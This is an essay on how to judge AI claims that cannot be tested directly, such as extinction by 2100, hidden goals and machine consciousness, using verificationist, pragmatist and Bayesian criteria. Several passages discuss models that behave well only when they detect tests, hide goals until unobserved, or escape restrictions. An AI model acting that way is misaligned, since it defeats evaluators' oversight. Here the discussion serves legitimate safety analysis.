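# How to judge claims about advanced AI that cannot be tested directly

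## Which claims about advanced AI cannot be tested, and why

Many claims about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cannot be checked when people must decide whether to believe them. One example is the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The year 2100 is more than 70 years away, and if the claim came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it.

Some people still act on such claims. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports both statements and describes lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento hurrying to write new rules.

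Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example if people survive but never again decide their own future. Survey questions often cover both outcomes together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reused a standard question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

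Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction by 2100 is as confident of it as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Evidence for a claim is any observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so it should raise the credence. Most evidence is much weaker than a good test, which more or less settles whether the claim is true. A piece of indirect evidence may only move a credence from 0.10 to 0.12. A long-range forecast is a claim about events so far ahead, usually decades, that people have to act on it long before they can find out whether it was right.

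Informed people disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10% to 20% in August 2026, though he called all such numbers wild guesses. The article also reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, and that Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks it a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These people are not all estimating the same event, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of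 human control.

Ignorance of what today's systems can do explains little of the disagreement over existential risk from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models (AI systems that produce text) to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Opposing sides on existential risk rarely differed over present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will gain new capabilities and whether people could recover from a failure. Both questions are hard to test directly.

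### Four obstacles to a direct test

Some claims are untestable only because the date they concern has not arrived. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives expected dates for a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Nobody could check the dates when they were published, though it was already clear what reaching the milestone would look like.

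Claims of this kind do get settled in time. For *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. At that point the experts could only estimate a probability. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

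Waiting to see whether a claim comes true is a poor method, though, when a decision is needed sooner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but they may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The problem is worse for a claim about 2100, because most of the people who must decide how to respond will not live to see whether it was right.

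Testing whether AI would cause human extinction poses a further difficulty, because the test would itself do the harm. A car maker can crash a car with dummies in the seats to learn whether passengers would survive, but nothing can stand in for humanity in a test of extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes the hypothesis that AI might cause extinction as one that "we should not test empirically" unless we are already confident that it is false. The paper adds that even indirect evidence usually requires somebody to build powerful AI, which raises the risk if the risk is real.

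The claim about extinction by 2100 also could not be confirmed even if it were right, because nobody would be left to do so, although anyone alive on 1 January 2101 could report that it was wrong. In the other kind of existential catastrophe, people survive but lose control of their future. They would struggle to establish that the loss was permanent because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a failure to recover during any finite period does not prove that recovery will never come.

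Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about something smaller than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, so in all but the very worst cases there would be survivors to count the deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes studying the steps that would have to come before extinction: how long AI systems can work reliably on their own, how quickly people notice hazardous behaviour, how well their interventions work, and whether essential services recover after a specified disruption. Each of these can be measured, but using the results to estimate the probability of extinction requires assumptions about future conditions and about events that no one has observed, as the paper acknowledges.

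Pure theory may not make up for the lack of direct tests either. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two people arguing over whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If no one had yet invented differential calculus, the two could agree to settle the matter with a formal model and still lack the mathematics to build an accurate one. A model of extinction by AI would have to represent many things, including human beings, their values and the ways a machine might escape its restrictions, and they suspect that any adequate model would be too complicated to analyse rigorously. They raise the possibility that existing scientific methods cannot detect the danger, if there is one. They also allow that it may divide into smaller problems that people can study separately.

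Another obstacle arises when a claim concerns a latent state (a property of a system, such as a goal, that people must infer because they cannot observe it). For example, someone might claim that a well-behaved AI model has hidden goals. One model might refuse to help with a cyberattack whenever a user asks, while another refuses only when it detects signs that it is being tested. Both refuse during the test, so the tester sees no difference. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves under stated assumptions that when a model can respond to such signs, good behaviour in a finite set of tests does not uniquely identify its underlying goals.

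Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before a company releases a model. Tests are still worth running because a bad result reveals a real fault, but a good result is hard to interpret. Waiting does not reliably help either, as it does with a dated forecast, because a model with a hidden goal may go for years without encountering a situation that would reveal it.

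People who disagree about whether a model has a hidden goal agree that it would be exposed if the model pursued it when it believed it was unobserved. For some other claims, people don't agree on what the evidence would be. The standard example is the claim that an AI system is conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that researchers cannot at present answer whether AI can be conscious, because they have no generally accepted theory of consciousness to apply. Existing theories conflict so much that a single system could count as conscious under one and unconscious under another. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports that being made of biological neurons is strong evidence of consciousness under some theories and hardly matters under others. Because people disagree about which observations are evidence,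 more data of the usual kind will not resolve their dispute.

Asking an AI system whether it is conscious does not help. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, including writing about inner lives, and then usually train them further in how to talk about their own consciousness. Either answer may therefore reflect only the training. Comșa notes that the same uncertainty affects humans who cannot report their experience, since, depending on the theory, consciousness begins anywhere from a few weeks into gestation to some time after birth.

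A claim can be untestable for several reasons at once. The most common version of the extinction claim is that a misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone. This claim is about the future, testing it would be fatal, and the misalignment might stay hidden until it was too late. The dispute about consciousness doesn't affect it, because an AI could kill people whether or not it felt anything.

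### Three questions to ask instead

When people cannot test a claim directly, they can still judge it by asking whether any possible observation would bear on its truth (the verificationist criterion), what difference believing it makes (the pragmatist criterion), or how probable it is given indirect evidence (the Bayesian criterion).

All three appear in the current argument about extinction, though usually not by name. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, takes the verificationist position in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying of scientific claims, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." The article also quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome.

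The mathematician Timothy Gowers puts the pragmatist question in personal terms in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He admits that he avoided the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. Anyone who came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years would have to ask whether they could go on living as before. Gowers says that this figure is not extreme in some circles, but he remains far too uncertain to take a position himself. On this way of thinking, even a small change in the risk can matter, because lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

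Anyone who answers the Bayesian question with a number may be accused of making it up. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reissued in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a reader would react if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. The reader would want to see the evidence, and they think estimates of extinction from AI should meet the same demand. They accept that concrete evidence may arrive too late, but they argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability beforehand.

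The three criteria can give different verdicts on the same claim, such as the claim that some AI system now in use is conscious. A strict verificationist will doubt that it has any factual content, since nobody can name an observation that all sides would accept as bearing on it. A pragmatist will take it very seriously, because anyone who believed it would have reason to support legal protections for the system and tighter rules on building more like it. A Bayesian may give it a low credence and go on to consider further evidence. Most experts lean against the view that current systems are conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* attempts to combine the evidence across rival theories of consciousness, but urges particular caution in interpreting the resulting probabilities.

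Other combinations are possible. "AI will cause human extinction before the end of next week" is meaningful, and anyone can check it in eight days, but almost everyone would consider its probability negligible. "By 2100 nobody will still be using any AI system now on the market" is almost certainly true, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on it.

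## The verificationist criterion: does the claim say anything that could be checked?

In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, tried to rid philosophy of questions that no experience could settle. Their verification principle held that a sentence has factual meaning only if some possible observation bears on its truth. The principle exempts analytic sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what their words mean. Under the principle, any other sentence that fails the test is neither true nor false. It may express a feeling, but it makes no claim about the world. Anyone who showed that a claim about AI failed the test could therefore stop arguing about whether it was true.

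The best-known English statement of the criterion is in Ayer (1952), *Language, Truth, and Logic*, first published in 1936. Ayer holds that a sentence is factually significant to a person only if that person knows which observations would lead them to accept it as true or reject it as false. His example of a sentence that fails this test is the philosopher F. H. Bradley's remark that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". The Absolute is, roughly, reality taken as a single whole, and Ayer could not conceive of an observation that would settle whether it evolved.

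Ayer held that a claim could be verifiable even if nobody could yet make the observation that would settle it. When he wrote, no rocket could carry a person round the Moon to check for mountains on the far side. But he knew what observation would settle the question, so the claim was verifiable in principle, though not in practice. Spacecraft have since photographed mountains there.

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna group, was more permissive still. In his 1936 paper *Meaning and verification*, he held that a claim about the far side would have meaning even if the laws of nature ruled out the journey, as long as somebody could describe the verifying observation without contradiction. He considered "waiting" a perfectly good method of verifying claims about the future. According to Uebel's *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents* (2019), Schlick's colleague Rudolf Carnap also wanted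 the observation to be possible under the laws of nature.

The claim that AI will cause human extinction easily meets Schlick's version of the criterion. Carl Hempel discussed a similar claim in *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950), an essay in the anthology *Logical Positivism*. Bertrand Russell had objected that the positivists would have to dismiss the statement that atomic war might exterminate life on Earth, because nobody could verify it afterwards. Hempel answered that the principle concerns evidence that is logically possible, whether or not anyone is there to collect it. Empty cities and silent radios would be evidence of extinction even with nobody left to notice them. The claim about AI is therefore meaningful, even though the danger of the test and the lack of witnesses make it hard to check.

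Ayer also had to decide how much the observations must establish. A claim is verifiable in the strong sense if experience could conclusively establish its truth, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. Requiring strong verification would rule out too much. "Arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of doses, and no finite number of cases can prove it for all of them. Claims about the remote past can also never be more than highly probable. Some positivists called scientific laws an important kind of nonsense, but Ayer thought the word "important" was a hedge. He settled for the weak sense and asked only whether any observations would be relevant to a claim's truth or falsehood.

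The claim "This model has a hidden goal" meets that standard, because what the model did when it believed itself unobserved would be relevant, but "This model has a goal that no observation could ever reveal" does not. Few people would assert the second claim outright, but someone who starts with the first can end up defending the second by explaining away every test the model passes.

### How the principle collapsed

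The positivists needed an exact rule for deciding which sentences pass, and they never found one. In 1936 Ayer proposed that a sentence is factual if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation sentence that those premises do not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin soon pointed out that every sentence passes this rule. Let S be the sentence about the goal that no observation could reveal, and add the premise "if S, then this screen is blue". Together they entail that this screen is blue, which the added premise does not entail alone, so S counts as factual.

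Ayer conceded the point and in 1946 restricted the premises a person may add. Under the new rule, a sentence is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if together with observation sentences it entails another observation sentence that they do not entail alone. It is indirectly verifiable if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable sentence that those premises do not entail alone. Each added premise must be analytic, directly verifiable, or capable of being independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. A sentence has factual meaning if it is verifiable in either way.

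The logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review of the new edition, showed that the repair fails. His proof needs three observation sentences, none of which entails either of the others. Let P be "the screen is blue", Q "the fan is on" and R "the door is open", and keep S as before. Now build a compound sentence, K:

K = (not-P and Q) or (R and not-S)

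In words, either the screen is not blue and the fan is on, or the door is open and the model has no undetectable goal. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose K and P are both true. P rules out the left half of K, so the right half must hold, and the right half includes R. K and P together therefore entail R, which P does not entail alone. That makes K directly verifiable, so it is a permitted premise.
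2. Suppose K and S are both true. S rules out the right half of K, so the left half must hold, and the left half includes Q. K and S together therefore entail Q.
3. If K does not entail Q alone, then S has added something. Together with a permitted premise it entails an observation sentence that the premise does not entail alone, so S is indirectly verifiable.
4. If K does entail Q alone, then each half of K must entail Q. In particular, R and not-S together entail Q. R does not entail Q alone, so not-S is directly verifiable.

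So either S or its negation passes, whatever S is. Step 3 applies in this example, because an open door and the absence of an undetectable goal do not guarantee that the fan is on. The revised rule therefore gives factual meaning to a sentence designed to have none. The outcome in step 4 would be no better for Ayer. As Hempel insisted, if a sentence can be true or false, so can its negation, so either both have factual meaning or neither does.

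A defender of Ayer might reply that logic applies only to genuine statements, so we cannot reason with a compound sentence that contains nonsense. Hempel later conceded a similar point about some of his own objections to older versions of the principle. Against Church, the reply is circular, because we would have to know which sentences are genuine statements before applying the rule that is supposed to identify them.

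Hempel had a simpler objection to the revised rule. If a sentence passes, it still passes when joined to one that should not, as in "this data centre is hot, and the Absolute is perfect", because everything that follows from the first half also follows from the whole. People make the same mistake in ordinary argument when they join a checkable claim about AI to an uncheckable one and then cite the success of the first as support for both. The remedy is to split the sentence and ask whether each half can be checked.

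Philosophers have kept trying to repair the rule. Blumson (2020), in *Relevance and Verification*, lists dozens of papers on the problem and reports no consensus that any repair works. His own repair replaces classical logic with a "relevant" logic, in which an if-then statement is true only if its first part is relevant to its second. This blocks the proofs that Ayer's 1936 rule admits every statement, but Blumson doesn't claim that it answers any other objection.

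W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that people test their beliefs in groups, and that when a prediction fails they can choose which belief to give up. He was rejecting an assumption behind the search for a criterion, that each sentence has its own confirming observations. He also denied that there is a sharp line between analytic sentences and the rest, which the principle needs to exempt the analytic ones. Hempel came to a similar view, that factual significance belongs to whole systems of sentences, roughly to theories. He thought it would be better to compare theories by how simple they are, how much they explain and predict, and how well the evidence supports them.

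The principle also seems to fail its own test, since it looks neither analytic nor open to observation. Hempel answered that it is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", which can be useful without being true. That is a fair defence, but it makes the principle less effective against opponents, who can decline the proposal.

The idea behind the principle has lasted better than the rules. Uebel notes that Quine himself accepted a "verification theory of meaning", and argues that a modest version still deserves investigation. It is still reasonable to ask anyone who makes a claim about AI what they would expect to observe if it were true that they would not expect if it were false. If they have no answer, the claim may be empty, or they may not yet have worked out what follows from it.

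### Falsifiability, logical form and dates

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called it unscientific to believe that AI will kill everyone. He asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

Karl Popper set out the demand for falsifiability in 1934. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. Popper used this criterion to separate science from other kinds of thinking, not to test whether a claim has meaning. He thought an unfalsifiable claim could be intelligible and could be true. So even if Andreessen is right, it follows only that the claim about extinction is not a scientific hypothesis, and whether anyone should believe it is still open.

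Whether he is right depends on how the claim is worded. *Verificationism* (2011), a University of Notre Dame course handout, explains that a single case can prove a claim that something exists, but no finite set of observations can refute it. One red swan proves that a red swan exists, but even if we saw a million white ones, there could still be a red one somewhere else. The reverse is true of a claim about every swan, such as "no swan is red", which one red swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove.

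"Some AI will one day cause human extinction" is like the claim that a red swan exists. Not having seen a case so far can't refute it, because one could always appear later. For the same reason, its opposite, "No AI ever will," can't be confirmed. Adding a date to both claims changes this, because if humanity survives past that date, the first is refuted and the second is confirmed.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
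|---|---|---|
| Some AI will one day cause human extinction | Extinction by AI, with no human left to see it | Nothing, while people survive |
| No AI will ever cause human extinction | Nothing, while people survive | Extinction by AI, with no human left to see it |
| AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100 | Extinction by AI before 2101, with no human left to see it | People alive on 1 January 2101 |
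| AI will not cause human extinction by the end of 2100 | People alive on 1 January 2101 | Extinction by AI before 2101, with no human left to see it |

The words "while people survive" are needed because an asteroid could kill everyone first. The first claim would then turn out false and the second true, though again nobody could report it.

Andreessen's charge therefore applies to the undated warning but not the dated one. It also applies, in a different way, to the undated promise that AI will never destroy humanity, because no amount of survival can prove that promise. But survival until 2101 would refute only the dated warning, and its author could move the date to 2150 without contradicting the undated one.

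Claims stated as probabilities are even harder to refute. If a researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, surviving those ten years does not show that the researcher was wrong, because the estimate implied a 90% chance of survival. A single event can refute a probability estimate only if the estimate was 0 or 1.

No set of observations can conclusively prove or refute a claim that mixes "all" and "some", such as Hempel's example, "for any substance there exists some solvent". Yann LeCun relies on something similar in the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, where he argues that throughout history countermeasures have emerged whenever there was a technological breakthrough. Extended to future AI, this becomes the claim that every dangerous breakthrough will meet some countermeasure. If somebody points to a breakthrough without one, a defender can answer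 that the countermeasure has not emerged yet. Even if every breakthrough so far has met one, the next may not. If the claim included a deadline, such as "within a year of each breakthrough", a single failure would refute it.

Roman Yampolskiy, on the opposing side, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Part of the comparison rests on the logical form of the claim. "This system will stay under control for ever" covers every future moment, so no record of good behaviour, however long, can prove it. But the same is true of any permanent guarantee, including one about a bridge, and people use bridges without such proof. The lack of proof does not show that control is likely to fail.

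Even a claim with a date and a suitable form can rarely be tested on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a hypothesis in physics yields predictions only when combined with further assumptions, and Quine extended the point to knowledge in general. Hempel illustrates it with the hypothesis that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped. The prediction that rods will appear under a microscope also depends on the theory of the microscope, among other things, so if no rods appear, one of those other assumptions may be wrong rather than the hypothesis.

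Suppose researchers think a model has a hidden goal and predict that it will misbehave when it believes nobody is watching. They set up a scenario to test this, and the model behaves well. The prediction assumed that the scenario convinced the model, that the goal called for misbehaviour in that situation, and that the model was able to carry it out. Someone who still believes in the hidden goal can argue that any of these assumptions was false. If the model misbehaves instead, a sceptic can likewise attribute the result to a confusing prompt or to the model playing a part. The best either side can do is state the assumptions before the test and check them separately, for example by measuring whether the model can tell such scenarios from real use.

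### Claims that only the end can settle

Philosophers of religion were discussing claims that no living person can check long before anyone raised the problem about AI. In "Theology and Verification" (1960), John Hick replied to positivists who thought that talk of God was meaningless. He imagined two people travelling the same road, one believing that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They meet the same hardships and pleasures and don't expect different things along the way, but when they turn the last corner, one of them will prove to have been right. Hick called this eschatological verification, or verification at the end of things. Schlick had already argued that survival after death was an ordinary empirical hypothesis with a simple method of verification: "Wait until you die!"

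In Hick's case, believers will find out that they were right if there is an afterlife, but nobody will be there to discover the mistake if there is none. The reverse is true of the claim that AI will cause extinction by 2100, because people will be around to check it only if it is false. Events could therefore publicly prove the people who warn of extinction wrong, but could never do the same to those who reject the warning.

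Hick's travellers also agree about everything on the road before the last corner, whereas people who argue about AI may expect different things over the next few years. If they do, they can learn something without waiting for the final outcome.

### Testing a claim against a rival

The philosopher Elliott Sober based an account of testing on this sort of difference. In "Testability" (1999), he argued that people always test a hypothesis against a named rival, and that the test works only if the two give some observation different probabilities. This account, contrastive testability, can handle probabilistic claims because neither hypothesis has to rule the observation out. The Bayesian criterion covers how far the observation should then change anyone's credence.

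Sober allows for Duhem's point by letting both hypotheses draw on further assumptions. But people must have reason to believe those assumptions, and that reason must not depend on already accepting either hypothesis or the observation. This restriction blocks the trick that defeated Ayer's first rule, because nobody has independent grounds for believing that if a model has an undetectable goal, then this screen is blue.

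On this account, whether the extinction claim is testable depends on which rival it is compared with. The extinction claim is that superintelligence will arrive and kill everyone. One rival is that AI will never get much beyond human ability in any difficult field. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026, was more probable if the extinction claim is true than if this rival is, so it counts in favour of the extinction claim. Another rival is that superintelligence will arrive and people will keep control of it. The proof was just as probable on that view, so it doesn't help us choose between that view and the extinction claim.

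Commenters on an internet forum about AI and reasoning argued over whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's claims could be checked. One complained that the institute claimed a deep understanding of intelligence and near-certainty of doom, yet made no distinctive predictions about what would happen before then. The commenter argued that someone who predicts an asteroid will destroy civilisation should be able to say where in the sky to look for it. The commenter accepted that the institute had recognised early how important AI would become, but gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil at least as much credit for that.

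Another commenter answered with a well-known cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who warn the dog predict that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. Their predictions are falsifiable when compared with the view that the fire will go out, and they are coming true. But someone who agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive makes the same predictions as the warners until the very end. The commenter concluded that whether a view is falsifiable depends on which rival it is compared with, and that if the two views' predictions cannot be told apart, both are equally unfalsifiable.

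A third participant objected that falsifiability is not symmetric and gave the example of the Second Coming. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the theory that he never will, but if he does not, that refutes neither this theory nor the theory that he will return someday. The defender of symmetry replied that each day without a return is slight evidence against the theory that he will come, and that this evidence adds up. The objector then suggested that they were using different definitions of falsifiability. Under the usual definition, a theory is falsifiable if some observation would logically contradict it. The objector preferred to call two theories that predict the same things "indistinguishable".

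That diagnosis seems right. Whether an observation can contradict a claim depends on the claim's logical form, and a claim and its negation can differ in this respect. For example, a single case would contradict "no AI will ever do this", but no observation to date can contradict "some AI will one day do this". Whether an observation can separate two claims depends on both of them equally. Critics who call predictions of doom unfalsifiable often conclude that the evidence favours their own view, but that would require evidence that separates the two views. If both views predict the same things up to the end, the evidence so far favours neither.

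The original complaint still has some force, because it was about confidence. A person who is 99% sure of doom because of a theory of intelligence ought to be able to derive some other prediction from that theory, one that people with other theories would not expect. If they can't, their certainty rests on the argument alone. The same applies to someone who is 99% sure that all will be well.

Opponents contradict each other about the outcome. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that in 82% of them no single person could hold both conclusions. To test such a disagreement before the outcome is known, each side would have to assign a probability to some nearer event. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, could each give a probability that engineers will regain control within a month of every serious AI failure over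 the next five years. If their probabilities differed, what happened in those years would favor one of them.

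## The pragmatist criterion: what difference does the belief make?

A pragmatist judges a claim by the difference it would make in practice. This approach grew from a rule, now called the pragmatic maxim, that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). To understand an idea, he wrote, we should consider which effects we think its object has that might conceivably matter in practice, and "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object". The maxim rests on the view that a belief is a habit of action, so two people who would act alike in every possible situation, however improbable, hold the same belief even if they word it differently.

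Peirce's simplest example is hardness. To call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything else touches it. In 1878 he thought that whether this diamond was hard was only a question of how to arrange our words. By 1905 he had changed his mind. He now thought the diamond was hard, because it would have resisted if anyone had tried to scratch it.

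Peirce's later answer suits claims about hidden goals better. Suppose a company deletes a model before anyone puts it in a situation that would reveal a hidden goal. On Peirce's first view, there is no fact about whether it had one. But the engineers would still want to know what the model would have done, because they may train the next one the same way.

Peirce defined the truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates will agree on in the end. He wrote that if humanity died out and another species took up the investigation, it would eventually reach the same opinion. By that standard, the claim that AI caused human extinction could be true even if nobody were alive to believe it.

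William James, Peirce's friend, made pragmatism famous and broadened it. In *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture he published in 1907, he recalls a camping party's argument about whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round the tree it is on and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James answered that he does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Some arguments about whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) are like this, because both sides agree about what the system can do. The answer does make a practical difference if a contract or a law takes effect on the day such a system arrives.

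James's version of the maxim covers both the sensations we should expect if a claim is true and the reactions we must prepare. Jackman argues in *James's Pragmatic Maxim and the "Elasticity" of Meaning* that including reactions is a real departure from Peirce. His evidence is what each of them wrote about the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine of the Eucharist become the body and blood of Christ, a change nobody can see or taste. Peirce thought it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to imagine they disagreed if they agreed about every effect on the senses, "here and hereafter". James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), thought the doctrine made a tremendous difference. Jackman points to believers' behavior, such as Catholics keeping the leftover wafers in a tabernacle and bowing to the altar.

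Jackman also notices that James wavers between the conduct a belief inspires and the conduct it dictates. Someone might put the chance of extinction within five years at 30% and go on paying into a pension as before. That belief has little content if only actual conduct counts, but plenty if we count the conduct it calls for, even though this person hasn't acted that way. The second reading is more useful for judging claims about AI, because it lets us consider what people would have reason to do if they took the claim seriously.

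### Believing ahead of the evidence

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford's general rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

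James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that this rule cannot govern every choice. He called an option live, forced and momentous when both possibilities seem real to us, we cannot avoid choosing, and the choice is important or irreversible. If evidence cannot settle such an option, he argued, our hopes and fears may decide it, because keeping an open mind carries the same risk of missing the truth. A man who puts off proposing until he is sure that the woman will prove an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. A Princeton University handout on the essay, also called *The Will to Believe*, adds that a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced.

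James accepted that people can usually wait for evidence in science. He also thought that belief is measured by action, so that anyone who forbids a belief forbids acting on it. This makes his disagreement with Clifford look larger than it is, because Clifford said that people often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, partly because they get better evidence by acting and watching what happens. Clifford's shipowner should have paid for an overhaul even if he thought the ship had only a 5% chance of sinking, because so many lives were at stake.

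James is right that people must sometimes act before the evidence is in, but having to act is no reason to change their credence. Letting people believe ahead of the evidence, as he does, would also allow a hopeful person to believe that AI will be safe and a fearful one to believe the opposite. That doesn't help a government that has to choose one policy for both.

James's argument is stronger where a belief can help to make itself true. A few robbers can loot a train, he wrote, because each passenger expects to be shot for resisting before anyone else joins in. If every passenger believed that the others would join in, nobody would try to rob trains. Similarly, AI companies that trust their rivals to honour an agreement to slow down have more reason to honour it themselves, and companies that think a race is inevitable help to bring one about. The argument doesn't extend to whether a finished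 model has a hidden goal, because hoping that it has none doesn't change the model.

### Beliefs that pay rent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a stricter demand in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007). He tells readers to ask what a belief leads them to expect, and above all what it rules out. In one of his examples, two people argue over whether a tree that falls with nobody near makes a sound. Both expect a recorder beside the tree to pick up the same noise, so they disagree only about what the word "sound" means. He also describes a student who learns that a novelist is "retropositional" because his books show "alienated resublimation". The student can repeat this in an exam but expects nothing in particular from the books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" and advises readers to discard them.

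The demand allows beliefs about things other than one's own sensations. Someone who drops a bowling ball from a roof needs beliefs about gravity and the building's height to predict when it will crash. From 120 metres, the ball takes about five seconds to land.

One objection is that beliefs can be useful in other ways, such as by comforting us, pleasing our friends or helping us act. Comfort is a poor reason to believe anything. The shipowner's belief gave him peace of mind and saved him the price of an overhaul. Helping us act is a better reason, and a belief can guide action without changing what anyone expects to experience.

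Suppose Ana and Ruth are both 60, and neither expects to live to 2100. Ana thinks that on the last day of that year a misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone without warning, unless people find a way to prevent it. Ruth thinks people will keep control of it. They expect the same inventions, news and test results until that day, and therefore the same experiences for the rest of their lives. If beliefs must make a difference to what the believer expects to experience, their disagreement is empty. But Ana gives money to research on controlling AI and votes for stricter rules, and Ruth does neither, so on James's version of the maxim they disagree about something real. Anyone who cares what happens to people after their own death should agree with him.

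Their disagreement matters in practice only while there is something to do. James imagined the world ending now and asked what difference it would make whether God or blind matter had produced it. He answered that the two theories would then mean the same thing, because nobody would have anything left to expect or prepare for. Similarly, if Ana thought extinction was certain whatever anyone did, she would have no reason to fund the research.

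Yudkowsky accepts some beliefs that no future experience could check. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), he imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, towards empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be so far away that it can never affect us again. He still believes that it will go on existing, because the laws of physics that explain what we observe imply that it will. A law that made photons vanish at that distance would be an extra assumption without evidence. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". Believing that a monster eats the photon would be belief in the "additional invisible", which he advises against.

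A commenter objected that arguing is pointless because someone who thinks the universe stops at that distance expects the same experiences as someone who doesn't. Yudkowsky's essay has an answer. Suppose people could send a ship to found a colony so far away that no message could ever come back. Whether the colony is worth the effort depends on whether the colonists will go on existing once they are out of reach.

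In a later essay, *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky considers the claim that on 22 March 2003 particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to check it, but he calls it meaningful and false. So he uses the demand for rent as advice about which beliefs deserve attention, not as a test of meaning.

The defence of the photon supports claims about AI only to the extent that the theory implying them is well tested. Physicists have tested the laws behind the photon many times. The theory that any sufficiently capable AI will seek power is much less well tested, so a prediction of extinction based on it gets only as much support as the theory deserves.

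### How probable is probable enough?

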